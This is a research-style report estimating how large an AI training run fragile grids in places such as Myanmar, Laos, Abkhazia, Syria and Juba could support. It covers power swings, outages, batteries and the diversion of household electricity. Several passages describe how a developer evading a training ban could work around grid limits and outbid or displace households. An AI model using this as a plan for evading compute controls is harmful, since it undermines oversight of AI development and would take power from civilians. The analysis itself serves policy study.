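If frequency falls too far, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers. This form of load shedding is faster than the planned cuts in Myanmar. On 50 Hz grids, relays typically disconnect the first block at around 49 Hz. Many generators disconnect to protect themselves below about 47.5 Hz or above about 51.5 Hz. Some small generators also disconnect when frequency changes faster than about 0.5 to 1 Hz per second. These are round figures from general engineering practice, and a fragile grid may use different settings.

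A 50 MW surge in demand would bring the 200 MW grid to 49 Hz in about half a second, before most governors could do much. The 3,500 MW grid would take more than eight seconds, and its governors should stop the fall before then.

The formula can also be used to find how large a sudden change would put a grid at risk. With an H of 3 seconds, a sudden change equal to 6 percent of running generation changes the frequency of a 50 Hz grid by 0.5 Hz per second, and a change of 12 percent doubles that rate to 1 Hz per second. An isolated grid is therefore at risk from sudden changes of roughly 6 to 12 percent. A grid that relies on small diesel engines or solar power may have half as much inertia, which would lower the range to 3 to 6 percent.

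Some weak grids are connected to their neighbors' grids. Laos's domestic network exchanges power with Thailand's, and Abkhazia has lines to Georgia and Russia. If a grid is synchronized with a larger neighbor, S includes the neighbor's generators, so frequency hardly moves. The power swing then passes through the connecting line, which may overload or trip. If it trips, the small grid is isolated.

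### Why thousands of chips pause together

The main source on power swings in training is *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. It uses power readings from a large training job on H100s.

Training proceeds in short steps. In each step, every chip uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results over the network so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and no chip can begin the next step until this exchange is complete. A chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while waiting. Depending on the job, power drops anywhere from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds. The chips pause for longer when the system saves its progress or recovers from a failure.

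Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, estimate that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 667 watts per H100 as seen from the grid, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts of facility power, so each pause in calculation removes about 44 percent of the site's peak draw while cooling and other equipment keep running.

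By that ratio, a 10 MW cluster would swing by 4.4 MW, which would change the frequency of the isolated 200 MW grid by about 0.18 Hz per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* assumes that the chips spend a fifth of each step waiting and that steps last one to ten seconds, so each pause would last 0.2 to 2 seconds. If the governors did not respond, frequency would rise by 0.04 to 0.4 Hz during each pause. That is unlikely to trigger load shedding, but it would happen thousands of times a day. A 200 MW grid could not tolerate a 50 MW swing, which would take about 75,000 H100s at a site drawing more than 110 MW.

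Ordinary ramping cannot follow changes this fast. Even the quicker gas turbines can change their output by only 10 to 20 MW a minute, according to Jensen and colleagues, so the 28 MW drop in their example would be over long before a turbine had matched it.

The frequency of the power swings can matter as much as their size. Parts of a power system have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can build up a large oscillation. In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. That range overlaps those in which long transmission lines can resonate (below 1 Hz) and neighboring generators can resonate (about 1 to 2.5 Hz). The shafts of large turbines resonate from about 7 Hz upward, and prolonged vibration at those frequencies can crack them.

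In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused such an oscillation across a very large area, even though the plant was small relative to the whole grid. Its output swung by about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. Jensen and colleagues write that the oscillation damaged generators hundreds of miles away, whereas Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption.

Data centers have caused oscillations too. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in northern Virginia, at about 14.7 Hz, that lasted for months and that the utility, Dominion Energy, traced to a single campus.

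Mughees and colleagues also simulated a 1 GW data center on grids of different strength, measured by *short-circuit capacity*. This is the power a grid could push into a fault, and it indicates how firmly the grid holds its voltage. When they reduced this capacity from 6 to 2 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), oscillations took about twice as long to die away. The system stayed stable down to 1.75 GVA, but weaker grids could not keep the site within its operating limits. The result comes from one model of one type of data center, and they warn against treating it as a universal threshold. Still, a site's connection probably needs a short-circuit capacity well above the site's own demand, which would rule out many remote substations.

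A data center's power supplies keep their output constant, so when the grid's voltage falls they draw more current, which on a weak line can pull the voltage down further.

Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that inference does not create power fluctuations like those from training. A group running a stolen model would therefore be easier for a small grid to supply than a group training a model, even if both drew the same average power.

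### When a whole cluster disconnects

A pause in training briefly cuts a site's demand by less than half, while a fault can remove all of it for hours. Most recorded cases come from the United States, where data centers are large enough for grid operators to see the effect.

The table combines figures from Conto's *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (2025), NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* and Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). ERCOT operates most of the Texas grid, and NERC sets reliability standards for North America. Wharton works for PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region.

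| Date and place | Load lost (MW) | Peak frequency (Hz) | Rise per 1,000 MW lost (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, Texas | 1,600 | 60.235 | 0.15 |
| July 2024, northern Virginia | 1,500 | 60.047 | 0.03 |
| July 2026, northern Virginia | 3,800 | 60.092 | 0.02 |

A similar loss raised the frequency about five times as much in Texas as in Virginia. Texas runs its own grid, while PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a much larger system whose generators all shared the shock. (Data centers and miners were only part of the Texas case. Oil and gas sites accounted for the largest share, and ten large electronic loads lost about 160 MW between them.)

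The 2026 loss was nearly 4 percent of PJM's load of about 100,000 MW. If PJM had been isolated, with an inertia constant (H) of 3 seconds, its frequency would have started to rise at about 0.4 Hz per second. A 100 MW cluster is 4 percent of the 2,500 MW that Myanmar's national grid delivers on average, and Myanmar has no neighboring grid the size of the Eastern Interconnection to help absorb a sudden loss of that load.

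In each Virginia case, the data centers disconnected themselves. They have *uninterruptible power supplies* (UPS), battery systems that take over when the grid's voltage dips and give backup generators time to start. In July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line, and automatic switches tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centers had controls that counted the dips and switched to backup power after the third within a minute. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand.

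In July 2026, data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power after a line failed, according to PJM. With less power flowing, voltage rose across the area, which led another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes by turning down generators.

Cryptocurrency mining sites behave similarly. Mughees and colleagues report 26 incidents in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which these sites dropped more than 100 MW during a voltage disturbance, shedding between 17 and 95 percent of the power they had been using.

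Faults that trigger such controls are much more common on a fragile grid. If a large cluster disconnected from an isolated grid, the excess power would raise the frequency, which could cause some generators to trip. The grid would then have too little power, and relays would begin cutting off customers. A single voltage dip could therefore cause a blackout even if every device worked as its owner intended.

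The cluster has to reconnect gradually for the same reason. If a 10 MW cluster returned all at once, the frequency of the 200 MW grid would start falling at 0.4 Hz per second.

### The largest-loss rule

Grid planners follow a rule called N-1, which requires the system to keep running after the sudden loss of any single component, including its largest generator. To meet this rule, the operator keeps enough spare output to replace the largest generator within seconds. NERC observes that planners have historically prepared for large losses of generation but not for comparable losses of load.

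The rule also applies to demand when a customer is very large. In its *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025), ERCOT tells planners to simulate the sudden disconnection of any large load they are assessing. ERCOT (2026) has also proposed that no single event should be able to disconnect more than 3,200 MW of load, the most it believes the Texas grid can lose while keeping its frequency stable. Jensen and colleagues cite a lower ERCOT range of 2,000 to 2,600 MW. According to its *ROS Report* (2025), ERCOT also wanted to limit any one large load to 1,000 MW, though market participants questioned the number.

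Texas is a useful comparison for an isolated grid because the formula depends on the ratio of ΔP to S, not on the size of either. Demand in Texas ranges from roughly 40,000 MW on a mild night to 85,000 MW on a summer afternoon, so a loss of 3,200 MW is between about 4 and 8 percent of the load. This overlaps the lower part of the 6 to 12 percent range.

On a weak grid, the simplest version of the rule is that a cluster should be no bigger than the largest generator the grid has survived losing. A grid that survives the failure of a 100 MW turbine can probably survive a 100 MW cluster disconnecting, provided the remaining generators can reduce output quickly. A grid with rationing has one advantage over most, because other customers are waiting to use the power, but operators need minutes to reconnect them and frequency changes in seconds.

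Many of the smallest grids fail the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep supplying its customers after losing any one component, even before a training cluster connects. If one power station supplies a whole town, for example, its failure blacks out everyone. A developer could ignore the rule and accept the blackouts, but those blackouts would also interrupt the training run.

### Checkpoints and the cost of each outage

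A training run can survive a power cut because its operators regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's parameters and the other data needed to continue. After a failure, they load the latest checkpoint and resume from there, losing any work done after it was saved.

Each outage therefore costs more than its own length:

time lost = length of the outage + restart time + work since the last checkpoint

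An unexpected cut falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. More frequent saving reduces the loss, but the chips do little useful work while saving. Under a standard approximation that John Young published in 1974, the best interval between saves is √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). If saving takes one minute and the power fails every four hours, the best interval is about 22 minutes, and an average cut destroys 11 minutes of work.

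Restarting can take longer. Staff or automatic systems have to restore the cooling, network and storage, test the chips, replace any that failed, and load the checkpoint onto thousands of machines. This might take half an hour at a well-run site and several hours at an improvised one.

A training run that would take 90 days (2,160 hours) on continuous power takes at least 180 days if the supply alternates between four hours on and four hours off. If the power is on for two hours and off for six, as in Myanmar's Ayeyarwady region, the run takes at least 360 days. The table adds a 30-minute restart after every cut and, in the last column, another 10 minutes of lost work.

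| Supply pattern | No losses | 30-minute restart | Restart and 10 minutes' lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours on, 4 off | 180 days | 206 days | 216 days |
| 2 hours on, 6 off | 360 days | 480 days | 540 days |

Shorter periods of power are worse even when the total is the same, because restarting takes up a larger share of each one. A site with a reliable schedule can avoid losing work by saving a checkpoint just before the power goes off, but it still has to restart. At 540 days, the run would exceed the ceiling of 14 or 15 months that EPRI and Epoch AI estimated. Yangon's milder rotation in late 2026, with 16 hours of power a day, would stretch the same run to at least 135 days.

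A fault too brief to stop the run can still slow it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out that every step waits for the slowest chip. Overheated chips or congested network links can slow a run by tens of percent for anywhere from seconds to hours. If low voltage stopped some of the cooling fans, the chips in the hottest part of the building could slow the whole cluster.

### How large a battery would the site need?

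An ordinary UPS holds only enough energy to last until a generator starts. A battery has to deliver 40 MWh to run a 10 MW load through a four-hour cut. Owners normally leave part of a battery's capacity unused to extend its lifespan, so the installed size would be nearer 50 MWh.

The battery must recharge while the power is on, and it loses some energy in the process. If it returns 85 percent of what it takes in, replacing 40 MWh requires 47 MWh. With only four hours before the next cut, recharging adds about 12 MW to the cluster's own 10 MW, so the site draws about 22 MW from the grid.

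If the grid supplies power for two hours and then cuts it for six, a 10 MW cluster's battery has to deliver 60 MWh during the outage and absorb about 71 MWh in the two hours of supply. Charging adds 35 MW to the cluster's own 10 MW, so the site needs a 45 MW connection, more than four times the size of the cluster. Its average draw over the eight hours would be only about 11 MW, but the grid would have to supply nearly all of that energy when everyone else on the same schedule was also using power.

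A developer that could afford the chips could also afford the battery. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour installed, a 50 MWh battery costs about $10 million, compared with around $210 million for the 6,700 H100s it would supply. Without a battery, the developer could finish in about the same time by doubling the number of chips and running them only when the power was on. That would require a similar peak draw and cost another $210 million, so buying the battery would be the better choice.

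Diesel generators are the other option. They do not increase the draw when the grid returns, but they would use about 10,000 liters of fuel to supply 10 MW through each four-hour cut.

The recharging load can disturb a small grid. If all 22 MW came on at once, frequency on the isolated 200 MW system would start to fall at 0.9 Hz per second. The site would have to increase its draw gradually over several minutes, which leaves slightly less time to charge and raises the peak.

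### Smoothing the swings

Developers can use software to reduce power swings by giving chips extra work whenever they would otherwise wait. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, which runs pointless matrix multiplications during the pauses. It could hold a chip at up to its full rated power and slowed the training by less than 5 percent. But the extra work wastes electricity, and a fault in the filler program can crash the training program. Google cut the size of swings by 47 percent by changing the compiler for its own AI chips, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

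Nvidia built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power level and limits how fast power can rise or fall. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. On a grid that already cuts off other customers, a 100 MW run would use around 10 MW just to keep its demand steady.

Even with GB200 power smoothing, brief peaks above the rated power leave a swing of at least 20 percent at the chip. Choukse and colleagues cite a utility that lets a 100 MW job vary by only 10 MW, a limit that this smoothing cannot meet. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that the hardware feature lasts one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, who include Nvidia engineers, call its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years. Even one year would be enough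 for a single 90-day run.

Batteries avoid most of the waste because they charge during the pauses and discharge when the chips resume work. Jensen and colleagues tested a battery and filter for a single rack of chips, which spread a sudden 80 percent drop in power over 30 seconds or more. Their prototype handled 10 kW, so a 10 MW site would need about a thousand of them. One large battery at the substation is simpler, but they note that it leaves the equipment inside the building exposed to the power swings and creates a single point of failure. *Communication Delay Robust Control* cites a finding that a large battery, of a type designed to support grid frequency, offset only 40 to 60 percent of the fluctuations, depending on the condition of the grid.

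A site that already had a 50 MWh battery for power cuts would have far more energy than it needed for smoothing, since a 4.4 MW swing lasting two seconds involves only about 2.4 kWh. The difficulty is that the controls have to detect each change and respond within a fraction of a second, while keeping enough charge for the next power cut.

None of these methods prevents a whole site from disconnecting. To prevent that, the owner has to adjust the UPS to tolerate short voltage dips and return to the grid gradually. Texas began to require this in August 2026, and NERC expects to add minimum requirements to its own standards in 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent proposals on computing loads to the federal regulator in November 2026. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine by the data center engineer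 Shalin Savalia, warns that some existing sites lack the equipment to comply. Wealthy utilities are only now writing such rules, so an armed group's utility is unlikely to have any, and the developer has an incentive to disconnect early to protect its expensive chips.

### A priority feeder, or a slower run

A *feeder* is the line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers. A cluster could avoid planned cuts altogether, as some of Myanmar's industrial zones do, if it had a dedicated feeder that the operator left out of the rotation. This is the cheapest remedy for anyone with enough influence to get it, and it removes the need to recharge a large battery several times a day.

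A dedicated line and a contract exempting the cluster from load shedding would not protect the training run if the whole grid failed, and the line would give a saboteur a single target. Exempting the largest customer would also leave the grid operator with less load to cut in an emergency. The operator can disconnect a 100 MW cluster with one switch, but cutting 100 MW from households means blacking out whole districts. If the grid's frequency were falling, the operator might disconnect the cluster despite the contract.

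A developer could reduce the cluster's strain on the grid by slowing training when demand is highest. The operator would have to slow all the chips together, because each training step waits for the slowest one. If a site halved its power draw for four hours every evening and its speed fell in proportion, a 90-day run would take 98 days. Pausing completely for the same four hours would extend it to 108 days. The chips could stay switched on during a pause to avoid a restart, though they would still draw perhaps a fifth to a quarter of full power.

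Companies have begun to test this kind of flexibility. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a British trial, involving the software company Emerald AI and the grid operator National Grid, in which an AI site used less power during peak demand while protecting its priority work. A site built for one training run has no lower-priority work to postpone, so any cut in power delays the run.

Being able to slow the cluster down helps most where power shortages last a few hours a day. In a dry season with too little power around the clock, the cluster would have to run slowly for months, and its owner would be paying for chips that did only part of the work they could do elsewhere.

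## What is the largest training run each grid could carry?

Myanmar's national grid could probably carry a training cluster of about 250 MW if whoever controls the grid gave the cluster priority over other customers. With current chips, that is enough for a 90-day run twice the size of Grok 4's. The towns on the Thai border could have carried about 20 MW in total, but only if the towns themselves had gone without power. A grid that is already rationing power can supply even a small cluster only by taking electricity from other customers.

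### Headroom, sudden loss and diversion

A grid that is shedding load has zero or negative headroom. Myanmar had a short break from load shedding in 2026. On February 1 the electricity minister announced that a new 500 MW gas plant had allowed the government to end its rotating cuts, according to The Nation's *Power rationing ends in Myanmar as supply rises; Household tariffs unchanged* (2026). By March 18 the ministry was rationing again, Eleven Media reported. Demand, damaged lines and a gas shortage had offset the new plant's output about nine weeks after it opened.

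The *largest-loss limit* is the biggest cluster whose sudden disconnection the grid could survive. Planning guidance for this mostly concerns power plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *What are Small Modular Reactors (SMRs)?* advises that a single plant should make up no more than 10 percent of a grid's installed capacity. The IAEA's *Interfacing Nuclear Power Plants with the Electric Grid* explains that losing a unit of about that size can bring down a small or isolated grid. It also reports that in September 2003, Sweden's grid survived the shutdown of a nuclear plant producing 1,200 MW, about 8 percent of the country's consumption. Five minutes later the grid lost another 1,800 MW, and the voltage in southern Sweden and eastern Denmark eventually collapsed.

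Texas is stricter about how much demand the grid can lose at once. ERCOT's proposed limit of 3,200 MW is under 4 percent of the state's record peak of 85,508 MW (Gravois 2025, *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*). A tighter rule already bars new projects from connecting in a way that lets one fault cut off more than 1,000 MW (Huang 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*). ERCOT may also have to hold four groups of large sites below the demand it has approved for them, because they could exceed 3,200 MW if they all used their full allowance (ERCOT 2026, *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads*).

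ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) describes how its engineers tested the limit at 2:47 a.m. on a March night because generators then had the least room to reduce output. Fragile grids have an advantage here because, when power is rationed, most generators that have fuel and water are already running at high output and have plenty of room to reduce it. However, their controls may no longer work well enough to use that room.

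Ten percent is therefore a generous limit, and a cautious planner would halve it. The limit should also be a share of actual output rather than installed capacity. For Myanmar, that means 250 MW, based on average output, instead of 670 MW.

The *diversion limit* is the power a cluster could get if a government or militia gave it priority over all other users. Where one power station could plausibly be dedicated to the cluster, the limit is that station's output. Elsewhere it is a quarter of the grid's average output. There is no rule for how much deprivation a population will accept, but cryptocurrency miners have taken similar shares. In Abkhazia they used about a quarter of average consumption, by the lower estimate of that consumption, and in Laos they reached 28 percent of peak demand.

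### A worked example at the border

The border towns' former Thai supply was about 20 MW. Over 90 days, a steady 20 MW comes to 43,200 MWh, or 1.56 × 10^14 joules. A cluster of H100s using 16-bit numbers performs about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so the energy alone would be enough for 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the computation used to train GPT-4. The run would use about 13,300 H100s.

Power outages would interrupt the 90-day run. If the cluster does useful work 80 percent of the time, losing about 34 hours a week, the total falls to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, took almost the same amount, 3.4 × 10^25, though the true number could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Current chips using 8-bit numbers would raise the enclave's total to 8.2 × 10^25.

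No single scam compound had all 20 MW. The 80 percent figure is an assumption, probably too low for a dedicated line in Laos and far too high for an ordinary connection in a country at war. A cluster with four hours on and four hours off would manage about 42 percent after restarts and lost work.

### The largest run for each grid

The table applies the three limits to six grids. Syria is the example of a mid-sized conflict state, and Juba, the capital of South Sudan, is the example of a very small grid. The Syrian figures are rough and date from early 2025, before new gas imports raised output.

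| Grid | Generation running (MW) | Headroom (MW) | Largest-loss limit (MW) | Diversion limit (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, national | 2,500 | −1,060 | 250 | 500 (new gas plant) |
| Myanmar border enclave | 20 | 0 | 2 | 20 (the whole supply) |
| Laos, domestic | 2,450 in the rains | 270 to 410 in the rains; −600 in the dry season | 245 | 1,600 (Hongsa, an export station) |
| Abkhazia | 180 | −160 to −170 in winter | 18 | 45 |
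| Syria | 1,500 | Negative | 150 | 375 |
| Juba | 27 | Up to 6 | 2.7 | 33 (main plant) |

Abkhazia's winter figure spreads the territory's annual shortage over the six months from November to April. Laos's rainy-season headroom is the power left after exports in 2022, and exports over the new line to China may since have used it up.

The next table converts the limits into the FLOP a cluster could perform in 90 days if it ran 80 percent of the time. The low end of each range is for H100s using 16-bit numbers, and the high end is for current chips using 8-bit numbers. The last three columns compare the upper diversion figure with GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP), Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) and the minimum estimate for GPT-6 Astra with 8-bit numbers (1.6 × 10^27).

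| Grid | Largest-loss limit (FLOP) | Diversion limit (FLOP) | × GPT-4 | × Grok 4 | × Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, national | 4.1 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 | 8.2 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^27 | 100 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Myanmar border enclave | 3.3 to 8.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 to 8.2 × 10^25 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Laos | 4.0 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.6 to 6.6 × 10^27 | 330 | 13 | 4 |
| Abkhazia | 3.0 to 7.4 × 10^25 | 0.7 to 1.8 × 10^26 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
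| Syria | 2.5 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 0.6 to 1.5 × 10^27 | 77 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Juba | 0.4 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.5 to 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

Only Laos could host a training run near the 2026 frontier on spare power, and only during the rainy season. Myanmar and Syria could host a run of the same or nearly the same size by diverting power from other users. Within the largest-loss limit, the smallest grids could support only runs two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier. Yet even 2 MW of H100s would provide three times the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

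Longer runs would raise all these totals. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. A year-long run could perform four times as much computation as a 90-day run, though few of these grids could supply a cluster with steady power through both the wet and dry seasons.

A developer can also get around the largest-loss limit. Abkhazia, Laos and the border towns have links to larger neighbors, which would absorb much of a sudden drop in demand as long as the links kept working. Elsewhere, the developer could disconnect the chosen power station from the grid and run the cluster on it alone. If the cluster tripped, nobody else would lose power, but the station would have to absorb every swing in the cluster's demand, and one broken turbine could stop the run. Alternatively, a large battery beside the cluster could take in the power the cluster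 had stopped using, then draw less and less over several minutes. To ramp 250 MW down evenly over 15 minutes, the battery would need to store only about 31 MWh, although it would have to accept the full 250 MW at first.

None of these methods produces more electricity. The harder constraint on most of these grids is whose supply the cluster would take.

### Who would lose power?

The ASEAN Centre for Energy reports that Myanmar uses 307 kWh of electricity per person a year and that 76.8 percent of the country had electricity in 2023. Households account for about 68 percent of consumption. Household use therefore averages about 270 kWh a year for each person with electricity at home, equivalent to a constant 31 watts.

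At that rate, a steady 100 MW would meet the household electricity use of about 3.2 million people, or 640,000 to 800,000 households if each has four or five people. The same power would supply only about 100,000 American homes, based on the figure of a million homes per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

Operators would probably lengthen power cuts across the country rather than black out 3 million people completely. A 100 MW cluster would use 4 percent of the national supply, so a Yangon household with 16 hours of power a day would lose about 40 minutes. With a 500 MW cluster, it would lose more than three hours. Actual household losses would be larger, because factories and other customers exempt from the cuts would not share them.

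Giving a cluster the gas plant built for industry would indirectly hurt households. The Nation's *Myanmar's new 'Economic Rate' sets electricity tariff at US$0.45 per unit* (2026) reports that the minister told businesses the public could now use power that industry had needed before. If the factories lost the plant, they would either close or go back to competing with households for power.

The number of people affected depends heavily on how much electricity each person uses. Abkhazia's average consumption is about 750 watts per person, including businesses and losses, so diverting 45 MW would take the electricity used by about 60,000 people, a quarter of the population. In Juba, diverting the main plant's output would leave nearly all its customers without electricity. Myanmar's isolated dams have few customers left, so diverting their power would affect few people.

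### Why a developer can outbid households

*Burma (Myanmar) electricity prices* gives a residential price of 75 kyats per kWh in September 2025, and Myanmar's household rates had not changed by February 2026. Large industrial users pay 900 kyats, 12 times as much. At these rates, moving 100 MW from households to a cluster for 90 days would bring in an extra 178 billion kyats. That is $89 million at the exchange rate in The Nation's report, or about $55 million at the weaker rate implied by the September prices. An official who received even a small share of this money would have a strong reason to approve the move.

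Electricity is usually a minor expense for the developer. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW American data center costs about $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, including the chips, the building and everything else. It assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, average use at 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent overhead for cooling and other equipment. On those assumptions, electricity accounts for about $590,000 of the total, or 7 percent. Electricity prices in Laos and Abkhazia are lower.

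Myanmar is a partial exception. At 45 cents per kWh, the same calculation puts electricity at $3.2 million a year. This raises the total cost by about 30 percent and brings electricity's share of it to nearly 30 percent, or about 20 percent at the weaker exchange rate. Electricity is then no longer a small part of the cost, but a developer who could afford the chips could still afford it.

How much a company would pay depends on how quickly it could start. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models a 100 MW data center over 12 years. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. A Wall Street analyst quoted in the study said that with power available, "you're going to get demand, whatever the power costs." A ruler who can hand over an existing power station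 by decree can let a company start quickly. The United Arab Emirates has the shortest building times in the study's comparison, partly because officials can tell state utilities to put AI first.

Their figures also show why an ordinary company would still avoid Myanmar. Industrial electricity there costs more than five times as much as in the United States. If losses rise in proportion to price, the difference would cost about $1.9 billion over the site's life, as much as a delay of three and a half years would. A company with a legal alternative would therefore wait, but this comparison would not deter a developer trying to escape a ban, who would have no such alternative.

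A data center's high bid for power does not mean that the country gains. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site would bring in nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.70 for each kilowatt-hour if it runs at full power. Myanmar's economy produces about $4 for each kilowatt-hour it uses, judging by the ASEAN Centre for Energy's figures for 2023. That average overstates what ordinary users produce with each kilowatt-hour, since much of the economy is farming that hardly needs the grid. But most of the data center's revenue would go to its foreign owners, and the households that lost power would probably receive none of it.

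### What stops diversion in practice

Neighbors can cut the supply where it crosses a border at little cost. Thailand's provincial utility earned about 600 million baht a year from its Myanmar connections, out of total revenue of 600 billion, according to The Phuket News. But the utility told reporters that it could not investigate inside Myanmar and often had to disconnect a whole line, including legitimate users (The Nation, *PEA clarifies on supply of electricity to border areas of neighbouring countries*, 2025). It sold to local concession holders, who resold the power, so it might not know that a training cluster was the final customer.

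The armed groups on the other side have leverage too. When Thailand cut two supply points in 2023, a Karen force aligned with Myanmar's army threatened to retaliate, according to Phaicharoen and Boonreak in *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar*. In 2025 Thai businesspeople feared that the militia controlling Myawaddy would respond to a power cut by blocking imports from Thailand, Thai PBS World reported. That trade was worth about 100 billion baht a year, roughly 170 times the electricity revenue. Thailand cut the power anyway, under pressure from China. It also cut internet access and deployed soldiers to prevent unauthorized reconnections, according to Bangkok Post's *Power cut to scam centres along Myanmar border*.

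Pressure from one neighbor can fail if another is willing to sell electricity, as Laos was to Tachileik. A treaty that relied on cutting supply would therefore need all the neighbors to take part. China is the neighbor that matters for the Wa and Kokang areas.

Attack is a more serious danger for a large site than for a small one. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub gives a typical capital cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a 100 MW site would put about $3 billion of equipment in one place. In Myanmar, fighters have destroyed transmission links worth far less. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data center in the United Arab Emirates, which suggests governments already regard such sites as targets.

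Insurance prices give some idea of the risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured after fighting with Iran began. At that rate, insuring the 100 MW site would cost $150 million, nearly three times its annual electricity bill at American prices. Instead of buying insurance, a militia would have to defend the building, the substation and every kilometer of line between the cluster and the power station.

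Public anger is harder to measure. The people most likely to notice longer power cuts live in cities, where even a military government has to keep some order. The authorities in Myanmar, Abkhazia and Laos have all put the public ahead of factories or miners during shortages, though often slowly. A ruler might be able to ignore complaints for 90 days but find it much harder to ignore them for the whole life of the chips.

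Anger would also make a site harder to hide. Cutting power across a large city for several hours a day would show in nighttime satellite images, and someone at the utility would know where the power was going.

### How the limits change over time

The power needed for a frontier run more than doubles each year, while these grids grow slowly or not at all. Myanmar's largest-loss limit of 250 MW is close to the 260 to 305 MW minimum estimated for Astra. EPRI and Epoch AI expect the largest runs to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028, and 250 MW would be 13 to 25 percent of that. Even if Myanmar added 500 MW of working generation in each of the next two years, the limit would rise only to about 350 MW. Diverting all of Hongsa's output might still support a frontier run in 2028 but would fall well short in 2030.

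Weather can also lower the limits. Xinhua reports that Myanmar's electricity ministry blamed severe El Niño conditions for the high temperatures that raised demand in October 2026. A dry year would leave less water behind the dams in Myanmar and Laos at the same time.

The power needed to match an existing model falls over time. The table uses the estimate that better methods cut the necessary computation by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year. It also assumes current chips with 8-bit numbers, a 90-day run and a cluster that works 80 percent of the time.

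| September of | To match Grok 4 (MW) | To match GPT-6 Astra (MW) | Largest new frontier run (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24–37 | 390 | At least 260–305 |
| 2028 | 1.5–4.7 | 24–50 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 2030 | 0.1–0.6 | 1.5–6.3 | 4,000–16,000 |

(Astra's 2026 figure is higher than what OpenAI needed because it allows for outages.)

On these assumptions, the 20 MW once supplied to the Thai border towns would be enough to match Grok 4 between late 2026 and spring 2027, and Astra between late 2028 and summer 2029. If Astra's training used more chips than the minimum OpenAI disclosed, matching it would happen later, by about half a year if the run was twice as large. Anyone able to buy better chips could match both models sooner.

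The 2030 figures extrapolate an uncertain rate over several years, so they deserve little weight. The dates also assume prompt access to improved methods. A year's delay in getting those methods would multiply the power needed by 2.8 to 4.

Juba's largest-loss limit is 2.7 MW, about a hundredth of Myanmar's. At the same rates of progress, even that would be enough to match Grok 4 between spring 2028 and spring 2029.
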